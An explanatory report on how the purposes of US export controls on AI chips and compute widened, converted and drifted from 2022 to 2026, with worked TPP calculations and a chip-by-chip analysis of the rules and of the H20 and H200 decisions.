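# How the goals of AI export controls and compute restrictions drift over time

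## What AI export controls and compute restrictions are, and what it means for their goals to drift

An export control requires a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Such rules have traditionally covered weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, mainly targeting China. Related restrictions have since covered rented computing power and AI models themselves. Officials have several times widened these measures, loosened them or explained them differently. The rules seldom include conditions for ending them.

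### What governments restrict

Chips are the most tangible target. AI developers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. A few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the design and manufacture of the best ones. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes that concentration as what made the controls possible.

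Customers can buy computing power, or compute, by renting time on such chips in someone else's data centre. The chips don't move, so a rule about shipping them may not apply. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that controls on chip sales do not stop an unsanctioned user in a restricted country from renting GPUs in an unrestricted one.

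Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on servers in the United States and sell access to them over the internet. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the capability crosses the border while the technology never leaves. The US Commerce Department nevertheless put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, then two weeks later lifted the licence requirement on one of them for a list of trusted organisations. The letter that lifted the requirement also dealt with "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gains access to controlled technology while inside the United States. The chip rules exclude deemed exports, according to *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*, a summary of the 2023 version by the law firm Akin Gump.

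In the United States, most of this work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and runs export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it authority over civilian and dual-use exports. Other governments' policies also matter, because a buyer refused by one supplier can turn to another. Japan and the Netherlands, which both make chip-manufacturing machines, have adopted restrictions equivalent to the American ones. Legislators can also act directly, and some have proposed banning the most advanced AI.

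### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a public list of controlled items. Each entry describes a kind of item by its technical properties, gives a reason for the control, and lists the destinations that require a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. The version in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, and to send a weaker band of chips to certain groups of countries, including China. It gave the reasons for control as "RS" (regional stability) and "AT" (anti-terrorism). These codes don't state a goal that anyone could declare achieved, so anyone who wants to know what a chip rule is for has to read the explanation BIS publishes with it and follow what officials say in public.

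Some shipments qualify for a standing exception. For the rest, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under its licence review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant can show why it should not. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. BIS can switch from one policy to the other without changing any technical limit, and the switch may matter more to a buyer than any change to the list.

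The main chip rules have been interim final rules, which take legal effect before the public has commented. These include the October 2022 rule and its successor, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), both from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). US agencies normally have to propose a rule and hear objections first. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from that requirement, and BIS also relies on a general exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. It still invites comments. For example, a correction to the chip entry took effect on 11 February 2025, and the public had until 14 March to respond.

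BIS can act even less publicly by using an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item. No public rule accompanies the letter, so competitors, foreign governments and researchers may learn of the restriction only if the company or the press reveals it.

### Total processing performance

To set a limit on chips, BIS needs a number for how powerful a chip is. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

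TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so multiplying speed by bit length puts fast, less precise arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale. The official formula is 2 × "MacTOPS" × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. A MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so an exporter can start from the figure on the datasheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The main threshold, 4,800, equals 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

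Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, shows where a careless reader can go wrong. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparse" data, in which half the values are zero and the chip can skip them, and a technical post by NVIDIA (2022) confirms that sparsity doubles the ordinary speed. BIS counts only dense data, with no skipping. The right figure is therefore half, about 989.5 trillion, and

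989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

which is more than three times the threshold. The 8-bit calculation gives the same answer, since the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, so that a small but efficient chip does not slip under the limit. For a group of chips, "aggregate TPP" is the sum of their individual scores.

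### Drift and adaptation

Drift here means that a restriction's purpose changes, or its scope grows beyond what its stated purpose requires, without an open decision to change the purpose. Adaptation is a change in scope that still serves the original stated purpose, such as closing a loophole. Neither term covers an open policy change, in which a government announces a new purpose and rewrites the rule to match.

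The 2023 revision of the chip rules is a fairly clear case of adaptation, because BIS widened their scope without changing their purpose. Nvidia had designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, to stay just below one of the 2022 limits. BIS then widened the rules, explaining that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications" (quoted in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily). If BIS had given the same explanation but used the wider rules to win trade concessions, that would have been drift.

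Most cases are less clear-cut. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, reprints a table from Streeck and Thelen (2005), *Beyond Continuity*, a collection on how institutions change without breaking down. The table separates gradual change that keeps an institution going ("reproduction by adaptation") from gradual change that turns it into something else ("gradual transformation"). Thelen shows that scholars of the German economy have put the same events in opposite categories. In the *Introduction* to *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen criticize earlier work for habitually treating every change as a minor adjustment to new circumstances.

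That habit is easy to fall into with export controls because their purposes can be so broad. According to CSIS, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called in September 2022 for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Almost any widening of the controls can pass as adaptation when the goal has no upper limit. The more loosely officials stated the original purpose, the weaker any claim that it has drifted, and sometimes nobody will be able to tell whether it has.

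### Three forms of drift

The most visible form of drift is growth in scope, where a restriction comes to cover more items, countries or activities than its purpose requires. This partly overlaps with what political scientists call layering, which *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines as adding a new policy on top of an old one in a way that changes how the old one works. Adding a rule on rented computing on top of a rule on chip sales would be layering, but lowering a threshold inside an existing rule would only be a revision.

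In another form of drift, the rule stays and its justification changes. Officials might adopt a measure to slow a rival's weapons programmes and later defend it as a source of revenue or a bargaining chip. Academics call this conversion, meaning that actors redirect an existing policy towards purposes beyond its original intent. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress passed it to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also a restraint of trade. Export controls can be converted without a court. BIS both writes the rules and decides on the licences, so a new review policy may be enough.

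Finally, a rule's effect can change as chips improve, even if its text stays the same. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.43 years. At that pace, a limit set at the level of the best chip on sale will be about one eleventh of the best chip's performance five years later. A control on frontier chips thus becomes a control on ordinary ones without any official deciding that it should. Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated that if the 2022 criteria had still applied in 2025, the best chip available to a restricted country would have trailed the best American one by a factor of 3.54.

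A hardware limit can also become less effective as developers learn to do more with chips that fall below it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and made up for their slower connections with better software.

Political scientists call this last form policy drift. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the word for changes in a policy's operation or effect without significant changes in its structure. The standard example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Accounts differ somewhat on intent. Hacker and colleagues write of rules "deliberately held in place", while Galvin and Hacker accept that lawmakers may just lack the votes or the time to update them. The second reading is more useful for chip limits because it is hard to tell from outside whether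 a rule went unchanged through neglect or by design.

Galvin and Hacker use "policy drift" only for rules that stay formally fixed. This report uses "drift" more broadly, to also include rules that grow and rules that acquire a new justification.

Thelen suggests that the likely kind of change depends partly on how much discretion a rule leaves to those who interpret and enforce it, and on how easily defenders of the status quo can block formal change. Where discretion is wide, weak blocking power favours conversion and strong blocking power favours policy drift. Where discretion is narrow and blocking power is strong, reformers tend to resort to layering. BIS has wide discretion and can issue rules without waiting for comments, so under her scheme the main change to expect in chip controls is in their justification. Outdated numerical limits should be more of a problem where a legislature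 has written them into a statute and would have to vote to change them.

### How a restriction can end

Suppose a government bans sales of a chip to some country. The ban has a lifting condition if it ends or loosens once a stated fact or event occurs, such as inspectors confirming that the country has closed a particular weapons laboratory. It has an expiry date, or sunset clause, if it ends on a set date, such as 31 December 2028, unless someone acts to renew it. It has a review clause if the law requires an agency to re-examine it at set times, such as every January. A review doesn't end the ban by itself, so the ban could remain in force after many reviews.

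Small parts of a rule can loosen on a schedule while the rest has no scheduled change. Under the 2025 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip factory must presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless it can show otherwise, for example by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, that limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The TPP threshold of 4,800 in the same entry has no such schedule.

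### What to ask of each case, and who needs the answer

Three questions apply to every restriction. What purpose did the government state? What changed afterwards? And what would have ended the restriction?

The restricted country has the most direct interest in the last of these. If nothing it does will get the restrictions eased, it has much more reason to build its own supply of chips than to change its conduct. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect controls to create strong incentives to build that supply, though they put the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at only 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025.

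The stated purpose matters more to allies. CSIS argues that the American controls will succeed only if other supplier countries join them, and a government that gave up sales to keep AI out of a rival's armed forces may object if the same rule later serves American commercial aims. Firms have to plan around these changes. Nvidia designed two products to fit the 2022 limits, but both came under control a year later. Anthropic responded to the June 2026 letter by restricting its models for every user, including those in the United States. Reddie finds that neither companies nor governments clearly understand where a provider's responsibility begins and ends.

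Judging whether a restriction worked requires a fixed goal. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 2025 criteria, applied in full, would open a performance gap of 23.6 times between unrestricted and restricted countries, compared with 3.54 times under the 2022 criteria. The wider gap would be a success if the aim was the largest possible lead, but possibly a failure if the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. They also cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery, which wholly failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe and which Britain abolished in the mid-nineteenth century. The policy failed if its goal was permanent denial, but the eventual spread of the machines does not show whether it delayed competitors long enough to help British mills.

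## The US chip rules for China, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security released its first controls on advanced AI chips. It rewrote them in October 2023 and extended them in December 2024. Each time it published its reasons in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, so readers can compare the stated purpose of each version.

### The stated purposes and Sullivan's speech

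In the 2022 rule, BIS said it was restricting China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization", which included nuclear weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance. According to BIS, China was using advanced computers for radar, jamming and electronic warfare, for designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and for AI systems that track its citizens. BIS also objected to China making advanced chips itself, because they could be used in the same weapons.

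The rule still covered every buyer in China, including purely commercial ones. BIS justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, which makes it hard to tell who will end up using a chip. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. The main exception was for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China owned by American or allied companies, where BIS would consider applications case by case.

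Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, had described a broader aim. He said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". He also said the technology sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could not only prevent harm but also impose costs on an adversary and weaken its forces over time.

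The rule's goal could be met, at least in principle. Inspections or a verified end to military-civil fusion, for example, could show that China's weapons laboratories and surveillance networks had stopped using the controlled chips. Such evidence would be very hard to obtain, and BIS did not say what it would accept.

The old sliding scale also had an end point for each chip. If the aim is to stay two generations ahead, a chip can go on sale once the United States has moved two generations beyond it. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and its Blackwell chips in 2024, so a two-generation rule would have allowed sales of the A100 at about the time that Blackwell chips reached customers. Sullivan's formula has no such end point, because however large the lead is, holding back one more chip might make it larger. The words "as possible" leave room for practical limits, since a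 control that drives customers to foreign suppliers could shrink the lead. But the formula doesn't define a large enough lead, which is one reason some later proposals would bring back the sliding scale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not use Sullivan's phrase in its 2022 statement of purposes. A year later, a commenter quoted his speech and described the rule as a significant shift in US policy. BIS replied that the controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described, and called his remarks an example of the administration previewing its plans. In the same answer, it tied the controls to sensitive national security activities and human rights violations. Both goals were now on the official record, and BIS did not rank them. This made later drift harder to detect, though it was not drift in itself, because Sullivan had announced the larger goal openly.

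### October 2022: two limits, and two chips designed around them

Under the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled a chip only if it met two conditions:

- its processing score, which BIS later renamed total processing performance (TPP), was 4,800 or more; and
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up both directions.

The second condition existed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. CSIS describes the underlying assumption as a simple equation in which AI capability depends on how good each chip is and how many chips a data centre can link together.

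A chip escaped the rule if it failed any one of the conditions, and Nvidia chose to lower the link speed. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 GB/s to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links. CSIS gives their speed as 300 GB/s, while other published figures say 400, but both are well under the limit. Nvidia did not reduce the chips' AI processing power. CSIS adds that manufacturers could also easily get around the link test by understating the speed or by selling chips with "configurable" links that buyers could speed up later.

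The 2022 rule covered more than chips. BIS required licences for items going into any supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and limited the help that Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China. It used foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Without them the controls would have achieved little, since many of the restricted chips come from factories outside the United States. The rule also widened the range of foreign-made goods that required a licence when supplied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations to which exports need special licences.

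In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security adapted the controls by extending them for the first time, to Macau, a Special Administrative Region of China. It did so because buyers there might pass goods on to the mainland.

### October 2023: performance density and more countries

BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. In its place the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced performance density, or TPP per square millimetre. The new chip entry had two bands:

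| Band | A chip falls into it if |
|---|---|
| Upper | TPP is at least 4,800; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92 |
| Lower | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence to ship data-centre chips in the upper band, and BIS would normally refuse one for China. For chips in the lower band, an exporter could notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether it could ship without a licence. The same procedure applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful consumer graphics cards. BIS exempted non-data-centre chips below that threshold altogether.

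BIS said that the density test was meant to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Suppose a company cut an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but the four together would do the work of the original. Each would still have the H100's density of about 19, so the new test would catch them all. The lower TPP limit of 1,600 applies only to chips that are also dense enough, so CSIS oversimplifies when it summarises the change as a cut in the limit from 4,800 to 1,600.

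Taken together, the tests put a practical ceiling on what Nvidia could sell to Chinese data centres without any notice or licence. At a TPP of 2,400, a chip would escape both bands only if its density was below 1.6, and

2,400 ÷ 1.6 = 1,500 square millimetres

Standard lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. A chip with a total processing performance below 2,400 only had to keep its performance density under 3.2, which was possible for a large chip. The ceiling for an ordinary single-piece chip was therefore just under 2,400. The 2022 rule had set no ceiling for chips whose links were slow enough.

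The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It wanted to stop them from getting advanced chips through "transshipment and diversion". For most of the added countries, BIS would presume approval of licence applications unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China.

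The technical revision was adaptation, since BIS had found that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The wider geographic scope is mostly adaptation too, since a licence requirement with a presumption of approval mainly lets BIS see where chips go. But BIS also said it was particularly concerned about countries "with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC", and such ties are a much looser ground for control than evidence of smuggling. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would extend licensing to nearly the whole world.

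The same revision narrowed some controls. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that BIS reduced the products and uses covered by one control on chipmaking equipment. BIS also removed a control on technology for computers containing the restricted chips, which it said it had never intended. After commenters warned of a chilling effect on universities, it clarified that the restrictions on Americans' activities did not cover published information or fundamental research.

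### Four chips under three rules

The effect of each rule is easiest to see by running real chips through it. Nvidia's published figures for dense data at 16 bits give:

- A100 and A800: 312 × 16 = 4,992, on a chip of 826 square millimetres, so density is about 6.0
- H800: 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,830, on 814 square millimetres, so density is about 19.4
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368, on 814 square millimetres, so density is about 2.9

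| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,830 | 300 or 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free | Free |

The A100 met both conditions for restriction in 2022, matching the link speed threshold exactly and exceeding the processing threshold by only 4 per cent. The H800 had more than three times the A100's processing power but was legal to sell to the same customers. This was a strange result for a rule meant to limit China's AI training, and it is the best evidence that the 2023 revision corrected a mistake.

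Nvidia designed the H20 after that revision, so the 2022 entry in the table is hypothetical. The chip has about 15 per cent of the H800's processing power and is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. Its density of 2.9 is under the 3.2 limit because Nvidia kept the large Hopper chip but disabled much of it. BIS no longer used link speed as a criterion, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s.

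Nvidia also gave the H20 very fast memory, at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed matters a lot when a company runs a finished model for its users, but neither TPP nor density measures it. The December 2024 rule controlled memory only as a separate product. Memory packaged with a processor counted as part of the processor, so the H20 needed no license until the government began requiring one in April 2025.

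### December 2024: memory, tools and companies

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. According to CSIS, HBM raised the speed of data supply from about 25 gigabytes per second with traditional memory to 3,350. Only three companies shared the market in 2023: SK Hynix with 53 per cent, Samsung with 38 and Micron with 9.

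The December 2024 rule restricted sales to China of HBM2E, an enhanced version of second-generation high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and all more advanced versions. CSIS reports that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and that the main AI processors of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, still depended on Samsung's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies the restriction by stating that HBM provides "necessary memory capacity and bandwidth" for advanced AI models and supercomputers.

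This is also adaptation, because a Huawei processor with Samsung memory could replace the Nvidia chips that China could no longer buy, and Sullivan had named memory alongside logic chips in his 2022 speech. But the list of dangers had grown. In 2022 BIS was concerned about the Chinese state's own weapons programmes, and now it also warned that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. A danger from non-experts could in theory justify restrictions on any country, and China could not remove that danger by changing what its armed forces do.

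The controls on chipmaking tools are harder to judge. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The American controls were supposed to hold SMIC at about 14 nanometres, a less advanced process. SMIC lacked the newest lithography machines. CSIS explains that it used older ones and built up each fine pattern through several coarser exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Equipment makers could also avoid the American rules by supplying Chinese factories from plants in other countries, as long as no Americans took part.

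The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by claiming jurisdiction over more foreign-made equipment, including machines containing chips that rely on American technology. It also added controls on tools useful for multi-patterning. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes that some of these tools are "node-agnostic", meaning factories use them for ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. By CSIS's count, BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List, including two investment firms that had promoted advanced chipmaking in China. BIS said it listed some companies to "impair their current or potential" production of advanced chips, and others to hamper their production of chipmaking tools.

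BIS had a good practical reason to extend its rules into ordinary chipmaking. CSIS describes two SMIC factories, one for advanced chips and one for older types, joined by a bridge with an automated overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them. A supplier could legally sell equipment to the older factory and still be supplying the advanced one. BIS now told exporters to treat such a physical connection as a warning sign.

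In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a commenter that its original rule "was not intended to impact legacy node semiconductors in China", meaning chips made by older processes. By December 2024 its main concern was that China wanted an entire chip industry "not reliant on foreign suppliers". It also noted that Chinese industrial policy harmed the technology leadership of the United States and its allies. BIS still connected these concerns to China's plan for a world-class military by 2049. But its target had widened from chips for weapons to an industry that might one day make such chips, which is closer to goal drift than anything else BIS changed between 2022 and 2024.

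### Closed loopholes or a growing yard

Biden administration officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies and open trade in the rest. CSIS considers the October 2022 rule the first example of this approach, because American companies could still sell less advanced chips and equipment to China.

Defenders of the later rules can argue that the set of technologies BIS meant to control stayed the same and that BIS was closing loopholes. Nearly every addition targeted a specific workaround, such as the A800, the foreign subsidiaries or the wafer bridge. Officials had also warned companies what to expect. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying that if a firm redesigned a chip to stay just under a limit while keeping it useful for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS also left some goods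 uncontrolled. The strongest example is the H20, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,368, which BIS would probably have restricted if it simply wanted the largest possible lead.

Critics questioned the breadth of the controls from the start. One commenter argued that China's military systems mostly use older, Chinese-made chips, which the controls barely affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that this may be true of some weapons, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips. Even so, restricting every commercial AI developer in China is a very broad way to reach a small number of military users. A member of Congress supported the aims of the 2022 rule but passed on a constituent's complaint that it was too broad, and asked BIS to keep it within its national security objectives.

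The controls also risk creating reasons for their own expansion. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described China's efforts "to respond to the impact of current restrictions" by funding its own toolmakers, and gave those efforts as grounds for more restrictions. If each control pushes China towards self-sufficiency, and self-sufficiency justifies the next control, the process has no natural stopping point. China had sought an independent chip industry for decades before 2022, as BIS would point out, but the controls may still have affected how fast China pursued one.

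Sullivan had warned against this kind of outcome. According to a transcript published by The Intellectual, a speaker introducing him in January 2024 recalled a 2019 article where he wrote about the need to connect competitive means to clear ends. Without that connection, the speaker said, American policy could "drift towards competition for competition's sake".

Much of this disagreement depends on how far military-civil fusion gives China's armed forces access to civilian computing. If nearly all advanced computing in China is available to them, then denying them AI requires almost the same rules as holding back Chinese AI as a whole, and the controls can cover most of the industry while still serving their original purpose. If their access is more limited, BIS should have been able to separate more of the civilian trade from the military trade. The rules on chips and memory fit the original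 purpose in either case, but the tool controls and company listings are easier to defend if military access is broad.

### Review without an end point

A commenter reminded the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to evaluate controls like these "on an ongoing basis", so that they do not damage American leadership in science and manufacturing. BIS agreed to regular reviews but set no dates, and it described their aim as finding out whether updates were needed "to make those controls more effective". Reviewers with that aim are much more likely to find gaps to close than controls to drop.

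Another commenter asked BIS to publish the policy reasons behind its existing controls on electronics and computers. BIS answered that it tries to share such background with its industry advisers, particularly in closed meetings. It added that the advisers and its own experts should regularly take a fresh look at the controls, "regardless of what the original rationale may have been for imposing controls". Such reviews can remove outdated rules, but they also make it easy to keep a control for a new reason after the original reason no longer applies.

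Public comment came late and had a limited effect on the rules' timing. The October 2023 chip rule took effect on 17 November. The Federal Register notice *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the comment deadline to 17 January 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* reports that BIS then released corrections on 29 March. BIS was still working through comments on the 2023 rules when it imposed the December 2024 controls.

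BIS set expiry dates on temporary relief from the controls, so the restrictions would tighten if nobody acted. In 2022 it let some companies keep using Chinese suppliers until 7 April 2023 to assemble and test restricted chips for customers outside China. A new temporary licence in the 2023 rule was due to lapse at the end of 2025.

BIS recognized that its fixed chip limits would become outdated. It exempted weaker chips made for uses outside data centres partly so that the new limits would not "increasingly control" such products. But the exemption stops at a fixed total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which ordinary consumer chips will pass as they improve. Beyond this exemption, BIS said only that its technical limits might need re-evaluation over time.

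The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named no fact or event that would end the controls when it explained the 2022 rule, replied to commenters in 2023, or gave its reasons in 2024. The closest it came was a promise in the 2022 rule to replace its controls with those of an international export control regime if one adopted controls on the same technology. BIS later said it would submit its controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 supplier countries that agree on common control lists. Such a replacement would change who sets the restriction, but China would still face one.

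When a commenter complained that the rules had boosted China's own suppliers of chipmaking materials, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and that China did not make. That reasoning suggests that a control achieves little once China can make the item itself. BIS promised to watch for such developments and adjust its controls "as warranted", but did not say that it would lift any of them. Fourteen months later, it responded to China's investment in its own toolmakers with new controls.

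## The H20 and H200 chips: sales to China reopened, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the October 2023 export limits. Nine months later it made it possible to sell the H200 to China, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power. Officials defended both decisions on national security grounds, though between the two they also talked about jobs, tax revenue and trade negotiations.

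### The H20: restricted in April 2025, released in July

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Five days later it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". BIS published no rule, and the requirement became public when Nvidia (2025) disclosed it in a securities filing. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

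The restriction was an adaptation, since it served the supercomputer controls of 2022 and covered the fast memory and links that TPP does not measure. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia expected a charge of that size. The restriction also applied to the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

On 14 July, three months after the government restricted H20 sales for the indefinite future, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences for the chip. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to keep its developers hooked on American technology, while holding back better products. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the same day that the H20 had been a negotiating chip in trade talks with China. Neither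 explanation addressed the supercomputer risk, and the chip had not changed.

On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the Treasury 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for the licences. He had first asked for 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had agreed to 15, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The payment did not make the chip any less useful in a supercomputer. The arrangement also appeared to conflict with the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

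There was little revenue to share. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in its third quarter, which ended in October 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). A 15 per cent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

### The December 2025 decision on the H200

Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced on social media that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved Chinese customers, under conditions allowing for "continued strong National Security". He also said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

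Officials had reportedly concluded that the bans since 2022 were pushing Chinese companies to build their own AI chips faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they reasoned that selling the H200 but withholding the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips could slow China's move to independence and still preserve the United States' lead. BIS had treated China's investment in its own suppliers as grounds for more controls in December 2024, but a year later officials saw it as a reason for fewer.

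### What the January 2026 rule required

BIS issued the rule that carried out this decision on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) removed no chip from the control list. It changed the licence review policy for China and Macau, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips that met these conditions:

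| Condition | What the exporter must show | Main goal |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Staying ahead of China |
| Volume | China and Macau get at most half the computing power that US customers have received in the same chip | Staying ahead of China |
| Supply | No delay to US orders and no diversion of factory capacity | Protecting American buyers |
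| Customers | No military or weapons users, and screening of remote users | Keeping chips from China's armed forces |
| Testing | An independent laboratory confirms the chip's performance in the United States | Verification, and revenue |

The performance limits closely follow the outlines of two products. On the makers' published figures, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS named, reaches

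1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900

with bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so it passes the TPP test by less than 1 per cent. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000 and fails both tests. In 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits, but this time BIS seems to have drawn the limits around chips already on sale. It gave no reason to think that a chip becomes dangerous in military hands at 21,000. The limits do keep Blackwell out of China, and the memory test fills the gap that the H20 had exposed.

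The volume cap limits the combined TPP of a chip model shipped to China and Macau to half the combined TPP of that model shipped to American customers since it went on sale. All H200s have the same TPP, so one may go to China or Macau for every two shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China could not qualify, because none would have been shipped to American customers.

The total also never falls, so retired chips still count towards China's allowance. US data centres are already retiring their H200s, according to Tang and Tran (2026) in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Tang and Tran cite other researchers' estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers have just under 1 million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make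 in 2026.

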